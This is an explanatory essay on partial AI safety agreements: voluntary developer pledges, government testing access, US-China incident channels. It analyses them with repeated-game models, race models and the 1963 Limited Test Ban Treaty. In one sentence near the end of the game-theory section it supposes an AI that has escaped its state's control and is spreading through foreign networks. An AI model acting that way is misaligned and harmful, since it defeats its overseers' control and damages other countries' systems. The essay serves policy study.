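# Partial safety agreements between AI developers, governments and rival states

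## What a partial safety agreement is and how to judge one

In a partial safety agreement, parties agree on one limited safety matter while remaining opponents on others. A company that trains advanced AI models may let a government test them while it fights the same government over regulation. Two rival states may promise to warn each other of AI accidents while each tries to build the stronger systems. The first major such agreements between AI companies and a government date from 2023, when the White House secured safety pledges from the leading developers.

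A party that cares about safety and distrusts its counterpart (the other government, company or rival state in an agreement) has two poor options. If it refuses to deal, the counterpart carries on as before. If it signs, it may get something useful, or it may only make the counterpart look respectable. Acting alone is little better. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. That may be slightly too pessimistic. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab restrains its research to the level that a coordinated industry would choose, its rivals slow down part of the way. Restraint without a deal may therefore help a little, but the restrained lab bears the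 losses alone.

### Three properties

A well-made partial agreement is bounded, verifiable and staged.

An agreement is bounded when the parties name the issue they are settling and leave their other disagreements unresolved. For example, *The Week in AI Governance* recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for AI but refused the other chapters, which it called overreach.

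An agreement is verifiable if one party can check whether the other keeps its promise. For example, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed giving an outside evaluator the same access as an employee, so that the evaluator could test during training whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold.

In a staged agreement, each party takes its next step only after the other has completed one. For example, a developer might give government testers access to one model, and to the next only after they have kept the first results confidential.

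Many real agreements only set bounds. The 2023 White House pledges covered eight topics, from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting them against theft, but nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the pledges (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

### Four kinds of agreement, and who can cheat whom

Conditions are adversarial when one party may gain by deceiving, coercing or outpacing the other. Which party could gain this way varies with the kind of agreement.

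When developers make voluntary pledges to governments, the company usually has the advantage. Examples include the pledges of 2023 and the White House Accord of September 2026, a one-page text on controls and audits. A company knows far more about its own models than the government does and often helps write the pledge, so it can use the government's approval to deflect scrutiny. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy scholar at Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, adds that the labs can revise their commitments alone.

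Giving government testers access shares some of that knowledge with the government. The main testing bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each side has reason to fear that the other will misuse the tests. A company may present a clean result as proof of safety, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which favours outside audits, acknowledges that a good one could help clear a company in a lawsuit and shift blame to the product's user. The government may use a test to punish a company. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that officials with wide discretion over safety evaluations could shut down the models of companies they dislike. Cato is suspicious of regulation in general, but this concern doesn't depend on its politics.

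Coercion is an even more direct threat in contracts with usage limits, which forbid a customer to use a model for a named purpose. A state customer can use powers that no ordinary buyer has against a supplier that insists on its terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose over limits of this kind. Checking compliance is also hard for the supplier, which may see little of what a military customer does with the model after delivery.

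The chief danger in an agreement between rival states, such as the planned channel for AI incidents between the United States and China, is secret cheating. The extreme case is breakout, in which one side leaves an agreement, openly or not, fast enough to gain an advantage before the other can respond. No court has authority over both states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that neither power can switch off the other's AI development, and concludes that the main reason to comply would then be to avoid damage to one's reputation.

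### What each side can get out of it

Room for safety work is the time, access, information or protection that people doing safety work have only because of an agreement. An agreement creates this room if it lets someone do something they could not do before.

Testing access is the clearest case, and its details matter. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* contrasts Amodei's proposed resident evaluator with China's existing rules, which let regulators inspect training data and algorithms but don't place an independent outsider in the lab on a continuing basis. Both are forms of access, but only the resident evaluator would be there while engineers can still change what they are building. Access also requires people to use it, and IFP, a US policy think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

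Outsiders learn from incident reports about failures that a developer or state would rather keep quiet. Staff protections let an employee report a danger without losing their job. A delay in development or release gives researchers time to work on safeguards, but it is worth little if nobody uses it for that.

The risks and benefits of joint technical work are harder to weigh, because a method for testing whether a model can do something dangerous may help someone build a model that does it. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan (2026) suggests in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

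A legitimacy gain is the standing, acceptance or relief from pressure that a party receives for signing, whether or not it complies. For a company, this may be a headline about responsible AI or a legislator's decision to delay a bill. For heads of state, it can be the meeting itself. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the political scientist James Chen told CNA, for *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Trump had badly needed a win after his party's midterm losses and that Xi gave him a stage, while Trump raised Xi's international stature in return. Both men received these benefits before anyone could know whether their promises would hold.

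A legitimacy gain is not wrong in itself. Legitimacy is often the only thing a weaker or poorer party can offer, and a developer that opens its models to real inspection has earned some credit. The problem arises when a developer gets that credit for signing and is never inspected. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on forensic DNA software, describes a similar problem called "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

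### Five questions to ask of any agreement

American law already has a standard for bargains with parties the government does not fully trust. When the committee that screens foreign investment (CFIUS) approves a risky deal on conditions, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former official of the committee explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The five questions below cover these requirements and add two considerations that matter more between opponents: whether the agreement will last and what each side must give up for it.

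1. *Did behaviour change compared with what would have happened anyway?* This is the hardest one to answer and the easiest to skip. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the White House pledges, and the average company got 53 percent. But the score records what companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024. A company that already tested its models before it signed would score well without having altered anything, and one that quietly improved its security would score badly. The paper recommends that signatories report what they did differently because of a pledge.

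2. *Can someone independent check it?* The check concerns the promise, which is a smaller thing than the safety of the model. UK AISI has stated that its kind of evaluation cannot certify a system as safe, a caution that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, repeat. An evaluator can still establish that a developer ran the tests it promised, on the model it promised, before the date it promised.

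3. *What follows a breach?* If breaking an agreement costs more than keeping it, careful parties stop being at a disadvantage, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues. Wording decides whether there can be a breach at all. The former CFIUS official would strike "believe" and "should" from any such text and write "will" or "shall", since nobody can ever show that a company failed to believe something.

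4. *Does it survive a change of leaders or interests?* In January 2025 a new US president revoked his predecessor's federal AI safety requirements. The voluntary pledges of 2023 outlived the same change of government, oddly enough, though a successor has little reason to cancel a promise that nobody monitors. Interests can shift even when leaders stay. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers during which the stock of compute (the hardware and processing used to train and run AI) keeps growing. The more compute there is, the sooner a secret effort can overtake the frozen frontier, so a pause that both sides wanted to keep at the start may stop being worth keeping later.

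5. *What was given up at signing?* Money and chips are easy to count. A law that a legislature then fails to pass is much harder to count, and may be the larger price. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Nautilus quotes in *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, summed up the White House Accord as "We agree not to be regulated." That is his reading of it; the text itself allows that its steps might one day become law.

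An agreement can fail one of these tests and still be worth having. A hotline between two capitals has no penalty for failing to respond, but it requires almost nothing of either side and might prevent a disastrous misunderstanding. A limit on training that nobody can check is harder to justify, because only the honest side slows down.

### Four positions on whether to deal at all

The argument for incremental deals is that even parties who do not trust each other can benefit from sharing information. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would each reduce risks for their own reasons, exchange limited knowledge about threats and testing, and treat any binding agreement as a bonus. He argues that officials need not take each other's word, because a technical conversation soon shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. He concedes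 that it does not show whether they will act on it, and he would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for looser controls on chip exports. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) similarly argues against a package deal and for keeping safety talks well apart from economic competition.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, would refuse an agreement with China. He said in September 2026 that China had already rejected slowing down, and that its AI promises, unlike Soviet nuclear promises, are impossible to verify: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports both his view and that of the China scholar Samm Sacks, who thinks a formal agreement may be near impossible but also unnecessary, since the two presidents could create political space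 merely by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. They are discussing different kinds of agreement. David Sacks's objection is strong against any limit on development, because a party can gain by secretly breaking it. The objection is much weaker against a notification channel, because a party that receives no notifications is no worse off than before, provided it does not assume that there is no danger.

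A state that distrusts a company can pass a law, an option it lacks against a foreign power. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew that conclusion in December 2026 after questioning the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports similar demands from a research institute that wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains the most capable models of its time. A law binds companies that would never have volunteered, but it doesn't reach labs in other countries, and it has to get through Congress first. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He suggests starting with measures that both parties might support, such as protection for whistleblowers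 and compulsory incident reports. The Cato Institute wants any such law to be narrow and to make the government argue for each shutdown before a judge.

Supporters of a comprehensive treaty think that partial deals leave most of the danger in place. Scholefield and colleagues propose strict oversight of every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, with a network of government institutes that could order a pause. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives this view some support. In it, a rule that imposes a 25 percent safety share on every lab cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, while full coordination cuts it to 4.1 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be relied on, but the gap between the partial rule and full coordination is very wide. A comprehensive treaty may not be achievable, however.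 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the US–China talks won't produce a single arms-control treaty, partly because Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI and Washington's own evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete.

Advocates of a treaty and advocates of incremental agreements are closer on the first steps than they appear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the most ambitious proposals, would begin with secure lines between officials, information exchanges and shared safety research. It would let the two powers test verification between themselves before other countries join.

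## When a rival gains more by keeping an agreement than by breaking it

Two parties that distrust each other can keep an agreement for years if each expects to lose more from its collapse than it would gain by cheating. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which helps explain why some modest agreements last while others that look just as modest collapse.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

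Suppose two AI developers agree to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Each quarter, each developer either complies or cheats by skipping the tests. If both comply, each earns R, the reward for cooperating. If both cheat, each earns P, the punishment, which is lower. A developer that cheats while the other complies gets to market first and earns T, the temptation, which is the highest payoff. Its compliant rival earns S, the lowest.

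If they play only once, each developer does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A developer that cheats gets T instead of R if the other keeps the agreement, and P instead of S if the other cheats too. So both cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

Developers who expect to meet again can threaten to retaliate. The harshest threat is permanent breakdown, in which each side complies until the other cheats and then cheats forever. The first cheater collects T once and P in every later quarter. Whether cheating leaves it better off depends on how much it values payoffs in later quarters, which the discount factor, *d*, measures. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next quarter is worth 0.9 today, and the same payoff a quarter later is worth 0.81 today.

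Complying forever is worth R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). Cheating today is worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Multiply both by (1 − *d*), rearrange, and complying turns out to be at least as good as cheating when

*d* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

A rival that cheats gains T − R in that quarter and loses R − P in each later quarter. T − P is the sum of these two amounts, so the threshold is low when the gain from cheating is small compared with the loss in each later quarter.

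The condition doesn't include the victim's payoff, S, because how badly cheating hurts the victim doesn't affect whether the other side is tempted. That harm still matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to sign. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two developers who each expect the other to cheat will still cheat, even if both are very patient.

All this assumes that the victim notices within one quarter. If it takes *k* quarters to find out, the cheat collects T *k* times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

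*d*ᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Since *d* is below 1, the left side shrinks with every quarter of delay. (The threat is weaker still if some cheating never comes to light.)

### Why a smaller deal is not always easier to keep

In a hypothetical example, a broad deal, such as a freeze on training more capable models, has T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

A smaller version of this deal is easier to keep only if the temptation to break it falls by a larger proportion than the loss that deters breaking it. If every payoff halves, to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the temptation and the loss both halve, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

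In a narrow deal where the developers exchange reports of safety failures, T might be 1.8, R 1.6 and P 1. A developer that reads its rival's reports and hides its own gains 0.2 in that quarter, then loses 0.6 in every quarter after the exchange breaks down. The threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

Suppose both developers are fairly patient, with *d* = 0.9, but each quarter there is a 50 percent chance of a breakthrough that ends the game, after which neither can reward or punish the other. A payoff next quarter is therefore worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times as much as the same payoff today.

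| Deal | Threshold | Cheating found after one quarter (0.45) | Cheating found after two quarters (about 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.50 | Fails | Fails |
| Broad, all payoffs halved | 0.50 | Fails | Fails |
| Narrow | 0.25 | Holds | Fails |

Without the risk of a sudden breakthrough, the narrow deal in this example would hold even if cheating took 13 quarters to discover, and the broad deal would hold even if it took six. With that risk, the narrow deal would hold only if cheating took no more than one quarter to discover.

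### The commitment problem

Retaliation deters a cheat only if the victim can still retaliate. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Expecting to be neighbours for many years doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. In the notation above, the cheat never faces P, so no discount factor is high enough to deter cheating.

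Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer an agreement that held to a fight, but nobody can enforce one and at least one side will have a reason to break it. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies pre-emptive attacks, like the gunslinger's, and preventive wars, which a state starts because its rival is growing stronger.

Preventive war is the closer parallel to an AI race. In Fearon's model, state A is rising, state B is declining, and they divide a prize in every period. A can promise to be generous later. But once A is stronger it will demand as much as its new strength allows, and B knows this in advance. B therefore has to compare a war now with a long peace on bad terms. War is the better choice for B when

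*d*p₂ − p₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)²

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war today, p₂ is its chance from the next period on, and *c* is what a war would cost B.

The speed of the shift can determine whether B fights. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the prize is worth 1 per period, *d* is 0.9 and a war costs B 2. If A's chance of winning is about to jump from 40 to 70 percent, fighting now is worth 4 to B. The best peace A can offer, which gives B the whole prize this period, is worth only 1.9, so B fights. If A's chance will rise only to 45 percent, the best peace is worth 4.15 and B accepts it. A's intentions are the same in both cases, and B understands them perfectly. B fights in the first case because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if A would never attack.

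AI could shift power between states very quickly. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war then. The pause that Gan models has a milder form of this problem, because keeping the promise means giving up more as compute grows.

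Fearon sees a partial solution, since a rising state may want to give away or limit some of its new strength to make an attack on it less likely. But some concessions make the problem worse. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. A deal that traded advanced chips for safety promises could go wrong in the same way, because the chips would strengthen the recipient in every later negotiation.

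### The stag hunt

Some rivals would cheat on an agreement only because they fear that their partner will cheat. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side wants to cheat even if it is certain that the other will comply. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, or either can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 3, a hare is worth 2, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter prefers to stay if the other stays, but a hunter who thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance of that does better on average by leaving to catch the hare.

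Fearon thinks two states could easily solve the problem by talking if it were only a coordination problem. That seems too optimistic for AI. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm's technology advances. Once that risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

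If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they never race beyond a definite limit. If they find out slowly, there are equilibria (patterns of behaviour that neither firm would want to change alone) in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. Talking is therefore enough only for rivals who already get information quickly and trust each other a good deal, which is why reassuring each other in small steps can matter.

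In this model, faster detection can also at first make early stopping impossible at moderate levels of trust, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped would rather wait and stop second. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

Some AI executives describe their position as a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. These statements are weak evidence of the companies' real preferences, because a company that planned to cheat would have good reason to say the same thing.

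A deal needs a credible penalty for cheating if the rival would cheat even on a partner that complies. If the rival would cheat only because it fears the other side will, it mainly needs evidence that the other side is complying.

### Models of the AI race

One of the earlier formal models of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains how it works. Several teams compete to build transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. A team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which pushes the other teams to cut theirs. The teams also differ in their enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. A team with no enmity values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with full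 enmity values it no more than a disaster.

The model accounts for the pressure to cut corners, but it can't show whether an agreement would relieve it, because the teams choose only once and nobody can break a promise and face the consequences. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, also object that the model's race becomes more dangerous when teams are told exactly how far ahead the others are only because it assumes that teams know precisely what it takes to win and that doing slightly more than a rival secures the whole prize. Nobody in AI development knows that much yet. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead assume that a small lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and they vary the size of that effect. The race is usually more dangerous when the effect is larger.

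According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers who want good outcomes face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs any more than irresponsible development. In the notation above, the money a developer saves by cutting corners is part of T − R. The argument doesn't apply where carelessness isn't cheaper. If customers or courts punish a careless developer quickly enough, it has no reason to cut corners, and the developers don't need an agreement.

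*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how rivals would behave as they watch each other over time, which neither of the previous arguments does. In the model, two firms can speed up or slow down whenever they like, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster is a risk only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing exactly as fast as safety research.

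The outcome depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with an effective hazard, roughly the steady rate of disaster that would make racing as bad as it really is. In one of their examples, where safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, no lasting restraint is possible if the effective hazard is below 0.5, because each firm does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 1.0, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, since a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are stable. At a hazard of 0.9, for instance, two firms that start level would both be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down alone against a rival that races regardless earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The threat of permanent racing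 can keep the firms pacing in this middle range, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Secrecy weakens that threat. When rivals can see a new model only at its release, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps even after the others find out. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before rivals find out stays below some maximum. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an outside evaluator who tracks a company's internal models would shorten that delay. So the resident evaluator that Amodei proposed could help hold an agreement together even without ever finding a dangerous model.

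Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. This suggests that an agreement could make later ones easier to keep if it gives people time for safety work and they use that time well. The model's main weaknesses are its assumptions that there are only two firms, that both know how large the danger is, and that safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. A third firm that ignored the agreement could undo it.

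### Sharing technology to keep a rival from racing

Stafford and Trager's own model, which they describe as preliminary, covers a different bargain, between a state that leads in AI and one that lags behind. Each can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery brings transformative AI and ends the race. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing for good.

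The leader gains a safe path to first place and has fewer accidents to worry about. The laggard gains technology without paying to develop it. The deal sometimes works best when the laggard is far behind. But when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep researching, the gap may have to be neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal holds only at a gap of two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard thinks it can win and prefers to race. At three or more, the leader isn't worried enough to share anything. Higher stakes can help the deal hold. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race less harmful, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

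Paying the laggard to stay out of the race fails in some cases where sharing technology works. The leader keeps pulling ahead while it pays, and eventually it can stop paying without any risk that the laggard will catch up. The laggard foresees this and starts racing while it still has a chance, so the deal never takes effect. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to punish the leader by resuming the race. Some deals survive even when the leader can't check whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example if transformative AI is still many discoveries away.

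Stafford and Trager compare this bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with civilian nuclear energy to states that gave up nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, and that in some studies states that received this help were more likely to seek weapons. For AI, the deal may work when the gap between the rivals is two discoveries but not when it is one or three, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that gap. The laggard must also accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first, and it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing agreeing to that.

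### Whether any promise holds near the end

A sceptic could still argue that agreements will fail when they matter most. If the first party to build a sufficiently powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, it will have no reason to fear retaliation. As that moment approaches, a victim has less time left to punish cheating. In the earlier example, if the chance of a breakthrough rises from 50 to 90 percent per quarter, the effective discount factor falls to 0.09 and even the narrow deal fails. If both sides foresee this, they may start cheating well before the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager's bargain likewise depends on a low chance that the next discovery will be decisive.

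Losing control of a powerful AI would also hurt the party that cheated. Suppose that a disaster is worth 0 to everyone and that a secret sprint has a 40 percent chance of causing one. In the broad deal, the payoff from cheating on a compliant rival then falls from 5 to 3, the same as the reward for complying. If the danger is any greater, a party that trusts its rival to comply has no reason to cheat, even in the last quarter, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result: when the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any delay in detection. In his analysis of surprise attacks, Fearon finds that no peace can enforce itself if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. A shared risk of disaster adds to those costs, which makes it easier for a peace to enforce itself.

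This reply is sound, but it depends on what each side believes. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent still values the sprint at 4.5 and will be tempted, however frightened its rival is. Fear on only one side may even make things worse, because the other side can count on the frightened one to hold back. Sheehan's claim that technical conversations reveal how seriously the other side takes a danger is therefore important. If two rivals can show each other convincing evidence that control might fail, that evidence may change what each wants to do, even if neither trusts the other's promises.

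Some agreements give states no temptation to break them. For example, a state whose own AI has escaped its control and is spreading through foreign networks may need its rival's help to stop it. That state then has a reason to warn its rival, even if the two will never deal with each other again.

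## Choosing what the agreement covers

Whether a rival wants to break an agreement depends largely on what the agreement covers. Negotiators can therefore make an agreement more likely to last by choosing its subject carefully, before they discuss inspections or penalties.

### Three tests for a subject

A subject is a good choice for an agreement if the harm would hurt both sides, cooperating wouldn't give either side's capabilities to the other, and the banned activity couldn't move elsewhere.

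Some harms fall on everybody. If an AI model helps a terrorist group make a new pathogen, the epidemic could reach both Beijing and Washington, so each government has its own reason to prevent it. Other harms fall on one side and may even please the other. A promise not to use AI against each other's banks, for example, holds only as long as each government fears retaliation.

It is hard to share safety techniques without also handing over capability, because some of them also make AI more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model both better behaved and more capable. Under Sheehan's rule of thumb, sharing such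 a technique is acceptable if it improves safety much more than capability. A government that thinks it is ahead may still refuse, fearing that its rival will gain more from the technique.

An agreement can fail even when everybody obeys it, because the forbidden activity can move to areas the agreement doesn't cover. This is called displacement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that both could still add missiles on submarines and improve their existing missiles. In 1979, a second agreement, SALT II, reduced launchers and bombers but let each side put several warheads on more of its missiles, so the total number of nuclear weapons could still grow by 50 to 70 percent.

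An AI agreement that capped only the size of training runs might fail in the same way. A developer could stay under the cap and use the computing power it saved to run finished models for longer on each problem. A ban on releasing a dangerous model could still allow the company that built it to use it internally. Restricted work can also move to people who never signed, for instance if researchers whose work becomes illegal in one country continue it in another.

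### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty comes closest to a model partial agreement between enemies, partly because its main flaw is easy to see.

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded nuclear weapons in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive fallout around the world. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Official talks on a test ban began the next year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the countries disagreed about how to check for underground tests.

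Other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away because aircraft could collect the debris. Underground tests were much harder to detect, since seismometers couldn't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. Moscow wanted to agree on a treaty first and work out the checking afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. They resumed in 1961 and stalled again. By early 1963, Moscow had offered two or three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven.

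Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, broke the deadlock on 2 July 1963 when he stopped insisting on a ban on every kind of test. He also withdrew his offer of inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, he reasoned that a ban covering only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water would avoid the question of inspections. The treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August, lets a country test underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves its territory. The negotiators left out underground tests because they couldn't agree how to check for them, although these tests mattered just as much to the arms race.

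The average person's yearly radiation dose from nuclear test fallout peaked in 1963 and had dropped by about 95 percent by the end of the century. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because radioactive material decays. But the written ban lasted much longer than the earlier informal pause in testing, which collapsed in 1961 and was followed by the Soviet Union's test of the largest bomb in history.

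Compliance was imperfect. According to the United Nations, a fully contained underground explosion releases far less fallout than one in the open air, but some underground explosions leaked. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, describes American and Soviet tests after 1963 that sent radioactive gases across international borders. The two governments had an informal understanding that spared both public criticism over these possible breaches. France and China never signed, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

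Nuclear testing continued at a high rate. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests, roughly two-thirds of which took place after the treaty. President Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme to win their support. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear weapons by making underground testing routine.

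Whether this counts as failure depends on the harm in question. When the tests moved underground, most of the fallout stayed there, but weapons development went on as before. The treaty protected public health well but did little to limit the arms race. People drafting an AI agreement can ask in advance whether the danger would persist if developers moved the forbidden activity to the nearest permitted place.

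### What a record of compliance proves

Parties to a partial agreement often have a good record of compliance, but this may mean very little. Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments couldn't control, and they thought help and discussion would work better than punishment.

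Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, although hers have 75 percent fewer rehearsals, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

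A better measure is the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing or the trend in the years before as a rough substitute. Counting only how many AI developers test their models after signing a pledge would repeat the school board member's mistake.

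Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement if the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues imagine two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider equal cuts. With a discount factor of 0.95, threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to suspend it forever can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

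The history of arms control fits this argument fairly well. The missile agreements of the 1970s required little, and the parties largely kept them. The 1922 Washington naval treaty between the great powers required much more, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced.

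The big cuts in nuclear missiles at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. Downs and colleagues accept that the agreements behind these cuts look deep and had little enforcement. But they suspect that it is unfair to compare the cuts with the old trend in weapons production, because Soviet politics had changed so much that the trend no longer applied. This explanation fits the START treaty of 1991 better than the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

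The Limited Test Ban Treaty was fairly shallow by this measure, since both superpowers could already test underground. It still had some depth. The informal pause in testing collapsed in 1961, which suggests that without a treaty they would have kept returning to atmospheric tests.

### Whether shallow agreements lead to deeper ones

Someone could accept all this and still favour a shallow agreement as a first step, because the officials who run it get to know each other, settle on definitions and build institutions that a deeper agreement can use later. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly argues that future cooperation on AI might depend on engagement now.

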